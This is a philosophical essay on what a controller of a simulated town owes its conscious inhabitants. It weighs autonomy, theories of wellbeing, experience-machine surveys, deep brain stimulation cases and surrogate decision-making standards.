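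The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it is not wrong to make servants who enjoy serving, provided that their desires are strong and coherent enough to survive careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. They say that the cow has no less moral status than the diners and should be able to see this, but its makers designed it to value its life less than the diners' pleasure in a meal. A further problem with Robo-Jeeves is that if his owner irrationally prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, he must have the same circular preferences. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that designers should give beings with human-like moral status a proper appreciation of their own value, a principle they call the Self-Respect Design Policy.

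Self-respect doesn't settle every case. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off on a three-day suicide mission into the Sun. It collects valuable scientific data on the way and dies in ecstasy, believing that it has freely followed its deepest values. A scientist might reasonably think such discoveries worth dying for, so Sun Probe doesn't obviously undervalue its life. They compare it with Second Probe, which robot parents raise and send to school. Second Probe starts with childish values, meets people who live differently, decides to become a solar scientist and eventually makes the same journey for the same reasons. At launch, the two may differ only in their memories.

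Schwitzgebel and Garza think that Second Probe chose its death more freely because it had time to consider other ways of living. They therefore propose a Value-Openness Design Policy, under which a being able to reflect on its values as humans do should have enough time and opportunity to explore and possibly change them. They also hold that makers have a duty not to "overcontrol" their creations.

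A critic could reply that Second Probe didn't choose its parents or its school, and that whoever did choose them shaped its values too. That is true of every human child, yet people still think it matters whether parents bring a child up or hypnotise him. The difference is one of degree and depends on whether the child can still come to disagree with his parents.

In the town, value-openness clearly rules out rewriting everyone's desires to fit what they already have. It may also require the controller to act. If the controller has filled the town with farmers and left it without books or visitors, the young woman might never discover that poetry exists. Nobody would have interfered with her mind, but she would have little chance to form values other than the ones the controller preferred. The controller could help by adding a library.

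None of this requires controllers to make people as happy as possible. Schwitzgebel and Garza say parents have no duty to produce the happiest children they can, and people with open values may well end up less contented. The young woman, for example, may read the great poets and realise she will never write as well as they did.

### Responsibility and meaning

People also want credit for what they do, and a controller who arranged everything might deprive them of it. Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, argues that simulators should leave the people inside their simulations morally responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

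1. People find more meaning in life when they are responsible for what they do and can take real credit for it.
2. People whose lives have meaning are more motivated to act, and simulators need them to act if the simulation is to serve its purpose.
3. So simulators have good reason to leave people responsible for their actions.

Wen imagines a woman who finds a cure for cancer. She has a stronger motive to work hard if people praise the cure as her own achievement than if their praise means no more than congratulating a stranger. The philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks life could have meaning without this kind of responsibility, for example through appreciating nature and art. Wen replies that this would suit only some simulations. It is hard to believe that a member of the French Resistance in a simulated Second World War would risk her life merely because she appreciated art, while thinking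 Hitler wasn't really responsible for anything.

This reason serves the simulator's interests, and she would no longer have it if she could get what she wanted from people who found their lives meaningless. But the first step can also support a different argument, that she ought to leave people responsible because it makes *their* lives better. By that argument, she shouldn't secretly write the young woman's poems for her, even if the poems would be better.

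The argument counts most strongly against interventions that cut people off from the results of what they do. A controller could rewind the town a few minutes after every theft and steer the thief home. A man might then set out to rob his neighbour every night for ten years and never succeed, so the neighbour would never have a reason to resent him and he would never have a reason to apologise. Wen thinks one sign that people are morally responsible is that others in their community can resent or appreciate what they do. There would be much less resentment or appreciation in a town where the controller kept undoing what people did.

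Wen's argument is a weak defence against meddling with minds, though. Wen mainly concludes that manipulation is compatible with moral responsibility, if we take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. Someone who chooses a simulation's starting conditions and lets it run is structurally like someone who sets up another person's mind so that he will make a certain choice. Wen thinks that people in simulations are still responsible, so manipulated people can be too. If that is right, the controller could implant a love of farming in the young woman and still hold her responsible for staying on the farm. Wen does say that converting a whole population to a religion would resemble a cult's brainwashing and be morally questionable, but the reason can't be that it takes away their responsibility.

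The argument also can't justify leaving the 50 in pain so that a doctor in the town can have the satisfaction of curing them. A doctor wouldn't normally want her patients to suffer until she had finished her research.

### Leaving communities alone

Some of the best arguments for leaving others to run their own lives come from the ethics of wild animals. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that we should treat communities of wild animals much like sovereign nations, with a right to their own territory and way of life. Wild animals suffer a great deal from hunger and predators, but a human programme to end all of it would place them under permanent management. Donaldson and Kymlicka allow some help, as long as it leaves a community able to look after itself.

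The same reasoning could bar a controller from running the town's council, settling its quarrels and matching its couples. The townspeople can do these things themselves, sometimes badly, and they would soon stop learning how if she always did them first. But sovereignty normally goes with an ability to deal with the ordinary problems of life. The townspeople cannot deal with a pain that only someone outside the town can turn off, so curing the 50 takes nothing away from the town's self-government.

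Clare Palmer reaches a similar conclusion about wild animals for a different reason. In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), she argues that we have a duty not to harm any animal that can suffer, but that our duties to assist animals depend on our relations with them. On her view, we generally have no duty to rescue a wildebeest from a river, but we do have duties to feed and protect domesticated animals, because humans have made them dependent.

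Palmer's view therefore doesn't excuse a controller from helping the townspeople. They depend on her at least as much as farm animals depend on a farmer, so she isn't in the position of a hiker who comes across a town in the wilderness. If she leaves them to fend for themselves, she is like a farmer who stops feeding his sheep and gives respect for nature as his reason.

Lem depicts restraint differently in *Non Serviam*, a review of an invented book by a Professor Dobb, who creates conscious "personoids" in a computer. *Personetics* (2005), a blog post about the story, quotes a passage in which their creator explains that a machine can hold up to a thousand personoids and lists powers much like those of the town's controller. He can change how the personoids perceive things or "liquidate" them.

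Dobb listens while the personoids argue about whether they have a creator and what they would owe him. He could add an afterlife that rewarded believers and punished everyone else, but he thinks that would be a shameless abuse of total power over innocent people. He also has electricity bills to pay, and he expects his university to make him switch the machine off one day. He plans to delay this for as long as he can, but he doesn't think he deserves praise for that.

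Dobb gives good reasons for not demanding worship, but they are not reasons for withholding a painkiller, so his restraint supports this view less than it might seem to. The blogger reads Lem as holding that created beings owe their creator nothing, but as fairly ambivalent about what the creator owes them.

### Whether leaving people alone is neutral

A controller who refuses to intervene still leaves people living under choices made for them, though she may think she is taking no side. She, or somebody before her, chose the default mood, the climate and the diseases, and the program applies those choices every day. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made nudges popular, point out that a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and any order makes people more likely to choose some dishes than others. Arranging the food at random doesn't avoid this, because students will still tend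 to take whatever is at eye level. Similarly, a controller who picked the town's default mood by rolling a die would still have given the 950 a mood that none of them chose.

It doesn't follow that she may change the settings whenever she likes. Every child has to grow up speaking some language and doesn't choose which, but that wouldn't entitle anyone to replace a grown woman's English with Portuguese overnight. By then she thinks in English and talks to her friends in it. The people of the town have likewise built their friendships and plans around their temperaments. Setting a mood before they exist therefore differs from altering it afterwards, even if neither is neutral.

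Changing a default is easier to justify when it doesn't reflect anyone's choices, as with a disease or a drought. If a farmer loses his crop because he ignored his neighbours' advice about rotating his fields, his own judgment contributed to the loss, and the controller has a reason to let him learn from it, though not to let him starve. If he loses the crop because the controller set the rainfall too low, he made no choice that she needs to respect.

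Winnicott's point about learning to cope still applies to the farmers, who might stop storing grain if the controller removed every drought. That is a reason for her to improve the soil once instead of delivering flour every morning. But many of the 50 people in pain could plan their weeks properly for the first time if the pain stopped, so someone who cares only about self-rule also has a reason to want it gone.

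For most of what the controller might do, autonomy limits the means she may use but doesn't change her duty to help. If she owes the 950 better lives, she can partly meet that duty with better harvests, a library or a dial on the wall, but not by secretly editing their moods. Their autonomy also doesn't determine whether she owes them anything. She can't cite respect for their choices as a reason not to improve the harvests, because they never chose poor ones.

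Sometimes autonomy does remove the duty itself. The controller can't supply some goods, like having written one's own poems, by doing the work for someone. And a competent adult can turn down help that the controller would otherwise owe him. Suppose one of the 50 knows exactly what a cure would do for him but regards his pain as a penance and wants to keep it. Unless hard paternalism is right, the controller should leave him as he is. But she should still cure the other 49, who have made no such decision.

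## Whether making people feel happier makes their lives better

The man who keeps his pain as a penance thinks his life is better with it. The controller can respect his decision and still think he is mistaken. Whether he is mistaken depends on what wellbeing consists of, and so does the value of raising people's moods. If a point of happiness is worth less than half a point of wellbeing, improving the harvests would do the town more good than raising people's moods.

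### Three theories of wellbeing

Hedonists think that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life better for the person living it, and that pain is the only thing that makes it worse. They count any good feeling as pleasure, from the comfort of a hot bath to pride in a daughter's exam results. They think friends and good health matter only because of how they make people feel.

Desire theorists think someone's life goes better when she gets what she wants. She has to actually get it, so a woman who wants a faithful husband is worse off if he has an affair, even if she never suspects it. Most desire theorists ignore wishes that rest on a mistake, such as a thirsty man's wish to drink a glass of bleach he thinks is water.

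Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The lists differ, but most include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure.

A hedonist will probably say that the penitent would be better off cured. A desire theorist will disagree if the penitent would still want the pain after thinking it through. An objective-list theorist will count the pain against his life but may count his integrity in its favour. The theories also disagree about what the four changes would do for everyone else.

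| Change | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the pain | The 50 gain a great deal | Nearly all of the 50 get something they badly want, and can pursue other things | The 50 lose something bad and find work and friendship easier |
| Improve the harvests | People gain as much as the extra grain cheers them up | People gain if they want the grain or what it buys | People gain if the grain brings health, or time for friends and learning |
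| Raise moods | Everyone gains the full 2 points | People gain if they want to feel happier, but their other wishes go unmet | People gain pleasure, but nothing else on the list unless they do more with their lives |
| Rewrite desires | Everyone gains the full 2 points | People gain everything or nothing, depending on which desires count | People gain pleasure but may lose achievement and knowledge |

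On all three theories, ending the pain makes people's lives better, at least for the 49 who don't see it as a penance. Raising people's moods is more disputed, though it isn't worthless on any of them. A widow who wants to grieve properly for her husband might get less of what she wants if the controller cheers her up. A hedonist would reply that she feels better, and that only her feelings matter to how well her life is going.

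### Wanting less

The theories disagree most about Change 4 because it alters the desires that one of them uses to measure a life. People often stop wanting what they can't have, and philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's example was the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen worried more about people who have gone without for so long that they hardly complain. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows said that their health was poor. Sen thought the widows were no healthier but had learned to expect very little.

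Rewriting the townspeople's desires would do to them overnight what hardship did to those widows over many years. A hedonist can still approve, because everyone would feel better. An objective-list theorist will also consider what people stop doing. If the young farmer no longer wants to write, she won't, and her life will contain less achievement however cheerful she is.

Desire theorists disagree about whether the controller should count the desires people have after a change or the ones they had before it. On the first view, the fourth change is better than the other three, because everyone ends up with everything they want. On the second, the fourth change does nothing for people, because they still lack what they wanted before.

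Derek Parfit showed what is wrong with counting only present desires by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake up every morning with a strong desire for another dose. If someone promised you a lifetime's supply, you would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet few people would take the offer. Parfit suggested that a desire theorist should ask what people want their lives as a whole to be like. Hardly anyone in the town wants a life in which somebody else reduces her desires to fit her circumstances, so this version of the theory counts against the fourth change.

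Another reply is to ignore implanted desires, meaning those that people have had no chance to reconsider in the way Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend. That would also explain why wanting less, which Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended, isn't always a loss. A townsman who stops caring about promotion after years of reflection can say why he stopped and can change his mind.

The 50 are the hardest case. A theory that counts only present desires implies that once they stop wanting relief, their pain is no longer bad for them. That is difficult to believe if the pain feels the same as before. A defender could answer that a sensation nobody minds isn't really pain, but if so, the controller has unintentionally cured the 50, and the −2 in the town's figures is wrong.

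### Nozick's experience machine

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974 and revised in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy offer you a machine that will give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life. You could seem to write a great poem or bring about world peace, and you would not remember plugging in. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

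Nozick thought that we would refuse, because we want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person and to live in contact with reality. The most convincing form of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most people would rather live in reality than plug in, even when they set aside their duties to others.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
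3. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it is good for people in itself.
4. So how a life feels from the inside isn't all that makes it go well, and hedonism is false.

If the argument works, it also refutes any other theory on which only mental states matter. It is slightly awkward for desire theorists too, because they have to say that the machine would be good for the minority of people who want to plug in.

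A townswoman who writes a poem has really written one, and the friend who praises it is another conscious person, so the town is not an experience machine. But a controller could turn it into a thousand experience machines by replacing everyone's neighbours with charming figures that feel nothing. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) says a substitution like this would disturb him even if the people it deceived never found out.

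Yudkowsky also discusses a pill that gives people the joy of scientific discovery without the work, which he would refuse to take. He thinks the full value requires both a real discovery and someone who enjoys it. Raising moods in the town would supply some of the enjoyment but no discoveries. However, he is describing what he wants the future to contain, and people can want it to contain things that aren't good for anyone in particular, so a hedonist about wellbeing could share his dislike of the pill.

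### Testing the machine

The first two steps of Nozick's argument are claims about what people choose and why, so researchers have tested them with surveys. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey in which first-year marketing and philosophy students each answered one of seven versions of the scenario. Nozick's own version was answered by 79 students. In another version, 77 students advised a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his time in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there.

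Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his scenario, a man apologises for a mix-up, tells you that your brain has been in a machine all your life, and asks if you would like to leave. De Brigard put this choice to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

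Two later studies changed what people were offered. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that improves how people feel but doesn't replace the world around them. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 Americans online about a machine they would enter alone, and told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

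| Survey | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers (2013) | Advise Boris to enter | 55% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in, knowing nothing of real life | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in, really a prisoner | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in, really an artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
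| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter alone | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |

De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. If people valued reality for its own sake, far more of them should have wanted to leave. The prison group is quoted most often but is the weakest evidence, since even someone who values reality highly might not want to spend it in a cell. The group who knew nothing about their real lives is better evidence, because only 54% of them chose reality, compared with 84% of the students who answered Nozick's version. Weijers warns that differences between the two samples could explain some of a gap like this.

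Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students would also lose everyone they knew by unplugging, so those who chose to stay may have done so out of loyalty to their friends rather than attachment to the familiar. Smith gave a similar scenario to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% preferred to stay in the machine. Among De Brigard's students, 59% had preferred to stay when he stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew.

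Weijers's first survey helps separate some of these influences. Support for the machine rose by about 16 points when he cleared up irrelevant worries in Nozick's version, by another 12 when students chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his time connected. Only the last step directly changed the status quo, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens status quo bias too. So the bias seems real but may explain less than half of the change.

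About a third of the students who turned down Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the rules of the thought experiment, such as that the machine might break. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this kind or imagined things the scenario didn't contain, compared with 39% of other people.

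Weijers's second survey suggests that much of what people value in "reality" is the company of particular people. About two-thirds of respondents said they would follow their families and friends into machines if those people had already gone, even though each person would meet only simulated versions of the others. In the first of the two groups, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to enter, but Weijers tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so that result could easily be due to chance.

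De Brigard (2025) returns to the argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and suggests risk aversion as another reason people refuse the machine. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. This helps to show that a virtual life can be good, but Second Life's users meet other real people there, so in this respect they are more like the townspeople than like someone alone in Nozick's machine.

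### What surveys can show about value

Surveys can't show directly what is good for people. Most of us want to be rich, but someone with no interest in money isn't necessarily making a mistake. Nozick's argument can survive this point because it uses people's choices as evidence that needs explaining. But that means survey results can weaken it. If familiarity, friends and fear of faulty machines explain most of the refusals, there is less left for the value of reality to explain.

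Weakening an argument against hedonism doesn't provide an argument for it. Weijers himself concluded that his fairest version, the one about Boris, gives no strong evidence either way.

Answers could split almost evenly even if almost everyone valued reality. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people who answer these questions are weighing what they would gain and lose. Someone who thinks contact with reality is good for her might still give it up for enough pleasure, just as someone who values her health might still take a dangerous job. Stevenson also objects that the experiments allowed only two answers, so participants couldn't say that they didn't know or found the choice difficult.

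One way to avoid the trade-off is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is in touch with reality. Roger Crisp and Eden Lin favour this approach. When Richard Rowland tried it in 2017, more than 90% of people said that a stranger should choose the real life. But he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would give.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that the comparison distorts people's judgment because it offers contact with reality as a "freebie", an extra that requires giving nothing up. If two hotels are identical except that one has a free sauna, most people will pick the one with the sauna, including many who never use saunas. A large majority in favour of the real life is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this doesn't make the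 comparison worthless.

People may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher asked. Some respondents refused to plug in because they had responsibilities to others, although the instructions were to set these aside. A father who refuses for his children's sake may still believe the machine would be good for him.

The pill is the most relevant test for the town's controller, because raising moods changes how people feel without changing their surroundings. The survey gives her no reason to think that nearly everyone would welcome having their moods raised or that nearly everyone would object.

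### A patient who asked to be happier

Doctors can already adjust some people's moods electrically. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by the German neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, discusses one such patient, whose story is retold in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*

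The patient, a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen about a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety was 8. At 2 volts his happiness was 3 and his anxiety was 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

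They agreed on 3 volts, which left the patient roughly normal on both scales. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage before he went home, because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the patient eventually gave in. After a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

Synofzik told him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people's moods need to be able to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. In the paper, he and his colleagues added that doctors needn't go beyond established therapeutic settings just because a patient wants them to, any more than heart patients decide how to calibrate their pacemakers. They saw nothing necessarily unethical in using stimulation to make people happier, but objected that it was expensive and that there was no good evidence it would benefit the patient. The device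 costs about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000.

A hedonist could accept most of this, because the fifth volt made the patient more anxious, and a mood that is too high can turn into mania, which often ends badly. The comparison with pacemakers is less convincing, because a patient can't feel whether his heart rhythm is safe but is the best judge of whether he feels happy.

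These reasons give the town's controller much less of an excuse, because she can seldom claim cost or ignorance. The point about rising and falling moods doesn't count against the third change either. If a good harvest used to lift a farmer's mood from 3 to 4, it would now lift it from 5 to 6. The point would count against keeping everyone's mood at the highest possible level, because a good harvest would then make no difference.

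Helen Mayberg, an American neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, sees her job much as Synofzik does. She says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and the rest is up to them. In the town, this would mean ending the pain and leaving the 950 at 3. But Mayberg is describing a doctor's job. Doctors have good reason to concentrate on illness, because they have limited time and a particular kind of training, but that reason doesn't apply to a controller.

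The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described a case to a Dutch newspaper that separates the theories more clearly. Stimulation did nothing for a young woman's compulsions but made her feel very happy, and she begged him to leave the settings alone. Denys switched the device off, saying that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy. On a hedonist view, he made her life worse unless he soon found a better setting. An objective-list theorist might reply that compulsions can keep someone from working or seeing friends, and that cheerfulness doesn't restore those things, although switching off the device didn't restore them either.

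L. W. Sumner's theory of wellbeing might handle the case better than the other three. He holds that a person's life goes well for her if she is satisfied with it, knows the truth about her circumstances, and judges them by her own values. On his view, the woman was better off with the device on if she understood that it was causing her mood, knew that her compulsions hadn't improved, and still judged that her life was going better. The townspeople could pass the same test if the controller told them what she had done, but not if she kept the change secret and they thought the weather was causing their good spirits.

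The difference between changing moods and changing desires also arises in medicine. In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) distinguish stimulation that acts on patients' desires, on their self-control and on their emotions, and argue that these differences matter for autonomy and identity. Synofzik's patient asked for a happier mood, so he could still have judged the result by his own values.

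Letting people set their own moods has dangers too. In 1986 the journal *Pain* described a woman with a device that let her stimulate an electrode in her thalamus, implanted to treat chronic pain. She found the sensation erotic and spent whole days using the device. Over two years she neglected her family and hygiene, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. If controllers let people adjust their own moods, they should probably set an upper limit.

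### What each theory asks of the controller

If hedonism is true and the controller ought to improve lives that are already good, she has a strong reason to raise moods. Better harvests would help the 950 only by making them feel better, and the mood setting does that directly and by twice as much. She would not object to rewriting desires in itself, though she might worry that people with no ambitions would neglect the fields and suffer later.

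Surveys are unlikely to change a hedonist's mind, because she can accept that most people care about reality and say they are mistaken about what is good for them. A stronger challenge to her view comes from comparing a real life with a simulated one that feels identical. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answer that we favour the real life because the person living it does some good for others. But suppose two hermits study the stars and never help anyone. One works out the truth, while the other reaches a false theory because the controller has faked his sky, and they feel exactly the same satisfaction. A hedonist who agrees that the second hermit's life has gone worse *for him* has given up hedonism.

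On a desire theory, the controller should find out what people want and help them get it. That might mean more grain for one household, books for another, and a better mood for anyone who would choose it. A desire theorist might change her mind if she couldn't find a good reason to exclude implanted desires. She also has trouble with desires that are fulfilled without the person knowing. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train and hoping that he recovers. If he recovers years later and you never hear of it, has your life gone better? Those who say no will probably require that people also know about or enjoy what they get.

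An objective-list theorist would say the controller should provide the conditions for friendship, knowledge and achievement, and let people use them. The controller would still have some reason to raise people's moods, because pleasure is on the list. The theory has difficulty with someone who has everything on the list but finds all of it empty. If that person's life isn't going well, then how people feel about their lives must count for more than just one item on the list.

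Good moods have some value under all three theories, so a controller who leaves the 950 at 3 can't defend herself by saying that such moods are worth nothing. A better defense is that nobody in the town has asked her for them.

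## Consent and guardianship when one party controls everything

Nobody in the town has asked for better moods, because nobody there knows the controller exists. She could introduce herself and ask people what they want, but that might change the town more than any of the four changes would. Until she does, she is deciding for people who can't tell her what they think. Relatives, doctors and courts do much the same for patients who are unconscious or badly confused, and their rules are probably the best guide she has. The comparison is imperfect because the townspeople, unlike those patients, could make the decision themselves if somebody told them about it.

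### Three standards for deciding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out two legal standards. The best interests standard requires the decision-maker to do what would be good for the patient, which has usually meant what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. Substituted judgment requires the decision-maker to try to choose what this particular patient would have chosen. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion but has refused blood all her life on religious grounds. A doctor following the usual idea of best interests would give her the blood, but one following substituted judgment would not.

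On the orthodox view, a surrogate should use substituted judgment, where possible, for a patient who used to be able to decide. She looks first for written instructions (an advance directive) and then for other evidence of the patient's values. If she finds neither, or if the patient has never been able to decide, as with an infant, she decides according to the patient's best interests.

Supported decision-making leaves the decision with the person being supported. A supporter might explain an operation in plain words, or help someone who can't speak to communicate their wishes. In England and Wales, nobody may treat an adult as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help them decide have failed. In *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, Craigie, Alley and colleagues (2025) collected 40 sets of guidance and found that most treat support as a way to bring someone up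 to the level of understanding the law requires. A rival view is that support should help people act on their will and preferences whether or not they reach that level.

### Does Article 12 forbid deciding for people?

The rival idea comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which recognises disabled people's legal capacity as equal to everyone else's. Legal capacity covers both having rights and exercising them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. *General comment No. 1* (2014), from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which interprets the convention, told states to abolish guardianship and all other substitute decision-making. Under the comment, if nobody can find out what an adult wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather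 than her best interests.

*General comment No. 1* originally defined substitute decision-making as a system that removes a person's legal capacity, lets others appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, *and* bases decisions on the person's objective best interests. The Committee's 2018 correction replaced "and" with "or". A law that lets a court impose a guardian on someone but requires the guardian to follow that person's own values could fall outside the original definition, but it falls within the corrected one.

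Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, argue that the Committee's position defeats its own aim of protecting autonomy. They imagine Daniel, a 23-year-old with schizophrenia, who writes an advance directive while he is well. In it he refuses older drugs such as haloperidol if he becomes psychotic again, but notes that he gets on well with a low dose of newer ones. A year later he is psychotic, believes the psychiatrist wants to poison him, and refuses everything. On the Committee's view, his refusal overrides the directive. Scholten and colleagues would first give him support and then test whether he can understand the information, see that it applies to him, reason about it and express a choice. If he can't, they would follow the directive.

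Two other UN bodies, the Human Rights Committee and the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, also disagree with the Committee and don't support an absolute ban, according to Scholten and colleagues. Canada entered a reservation to Article 12, mainly to protect its own substitute decision-making, as *Is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Impacting Mental Health Laws and Policies in High-Income Countries?* explains. The Committee hasn't softened its position. In 2025 it advised North Korea to abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making", according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

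In practice the two sides are closer than their language suggests. *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts* defends the Committee on the grounds that others may still act on their best interpretation of a person's will and preferences when real communication is impossible, though it concedes that some people call this substitution under another name. Craigie and colleagues describe an Australian proposal that puts support and substitution on a spectrum, so a decision made for someone can count as support if it centres on her will and preferences. Both sides would let somebody act for a woman in a coma on the basis of her own values, but they disagree about Daniel, who is clearly saying no.

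Nobody in the town has to be in Daniel's position, so the controller can rely more on what the two sides agree on. Both put a person's own values ahead of a general idea of what is good for people, and both would want the controller to ask any competent adult who can answer.

### How well do people predict each other's wishes?

Substituted judgment works only as well as the surrogate, the person deciding for the patient, can predict what the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the same team's 2006 systematic review of 16 studies, which put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. One scenario asked whether a patient in a coma after a stroke would want doctors to try to restart his heart. Patients answered for themselves, and surrogates separately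 predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Surrogates chosen by patients were no better at predicting their preferences than those the law would have assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help. A later table of studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* shows similar accuracy, with agreement ranging from 33% to 100% and a median of 71%. However, it includes a 1994 study in which surrogates predicted better if they had discussed the patient's preferences with them.

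A surrogate's high score can be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that, in 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates did no better than chance at predicting whether patients would want to join a certain kind of clinical trial.

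Shalowitz and colleagues tried something close to the stranger's method. They predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. They were right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% in the same scenarios, so knowing the patient personally seems not to have made predictions more accurate. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

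Surrogates may go wrong partly because they consider things other than what the patient would want. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people couldn't fully set aside their own wishes when deciding for a partner, and suggests that differing attitudes to risk explain some of the errors. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's wellbeing than to the patient's preferences. A controller who cares a lot about the happiness of simulated people could easily do the same.

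If the controller were no better than these surrogates at predicting who wants a higher mood, she would be wrong about 320 of the thousand. She ought to do better, since she can read their minds. But a dispute about medical software suggests a limit. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, favour using language models to predict what an individual patient would want. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the patient's messages and posts contain real evidence of her preferences, people can read it themselves, and if they don't, the model is only producing something plausible. Likewise, the controller can look up a townswoman's view of artificial cheerfulness only if the townswoman has already formed one.

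### The standards in the town

| Change | Best interests | Substituted judgment | Supported decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the pain | Yes, for all 50 | Yes, for 49 of them | Cure those who say yes |
| Improve the harvests | Yes | Yes, for nearly everyone | The town would have to decide together |
| Raise moods | Depends on what wellbeing is | Varies from person to person | Raise the moods of those who say yes |
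| Rewrite desires | Depends on what wellbeing is | No, for nearly everyone | Hardly anyone would say yes |

Under substituted judgment, the controller would cure everyone except the man who keeps his pain as a penance. The controller would cure him too under a generic best interests standard, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a more careful version would take his values into account.

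The controller can cure the other 49 without introducing herself. They have wanted the pain to stop for years, and each day she spent arranging a consultation would be another day of pain. Doctors treat unconscious accident victims on much weaker evidence of what they want. Raising moods is less urgent, so she has time to ask first. People split almost evenly over the pill that would improve how they felt, so one decision for the whole town would go against a large minority either way.

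A controller who can predict people's answers still has reason to ask them. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decision somebody makes for them or about who makes it. A man may be annoyed that his brother ordered for him in a restaurant, even if he would have chosen the same dish. He would presumably mind more if someone else chose his temperament.

### Agreeing to be created

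Nobody can consent to being created, because there is nobody to ask beforehand. Parents don't wrong their children merely by failing to ask, and the controller of a simulation probably doesn't wrong the simulated people that way either. But she can't claim later that they consented to the lives she gave them.

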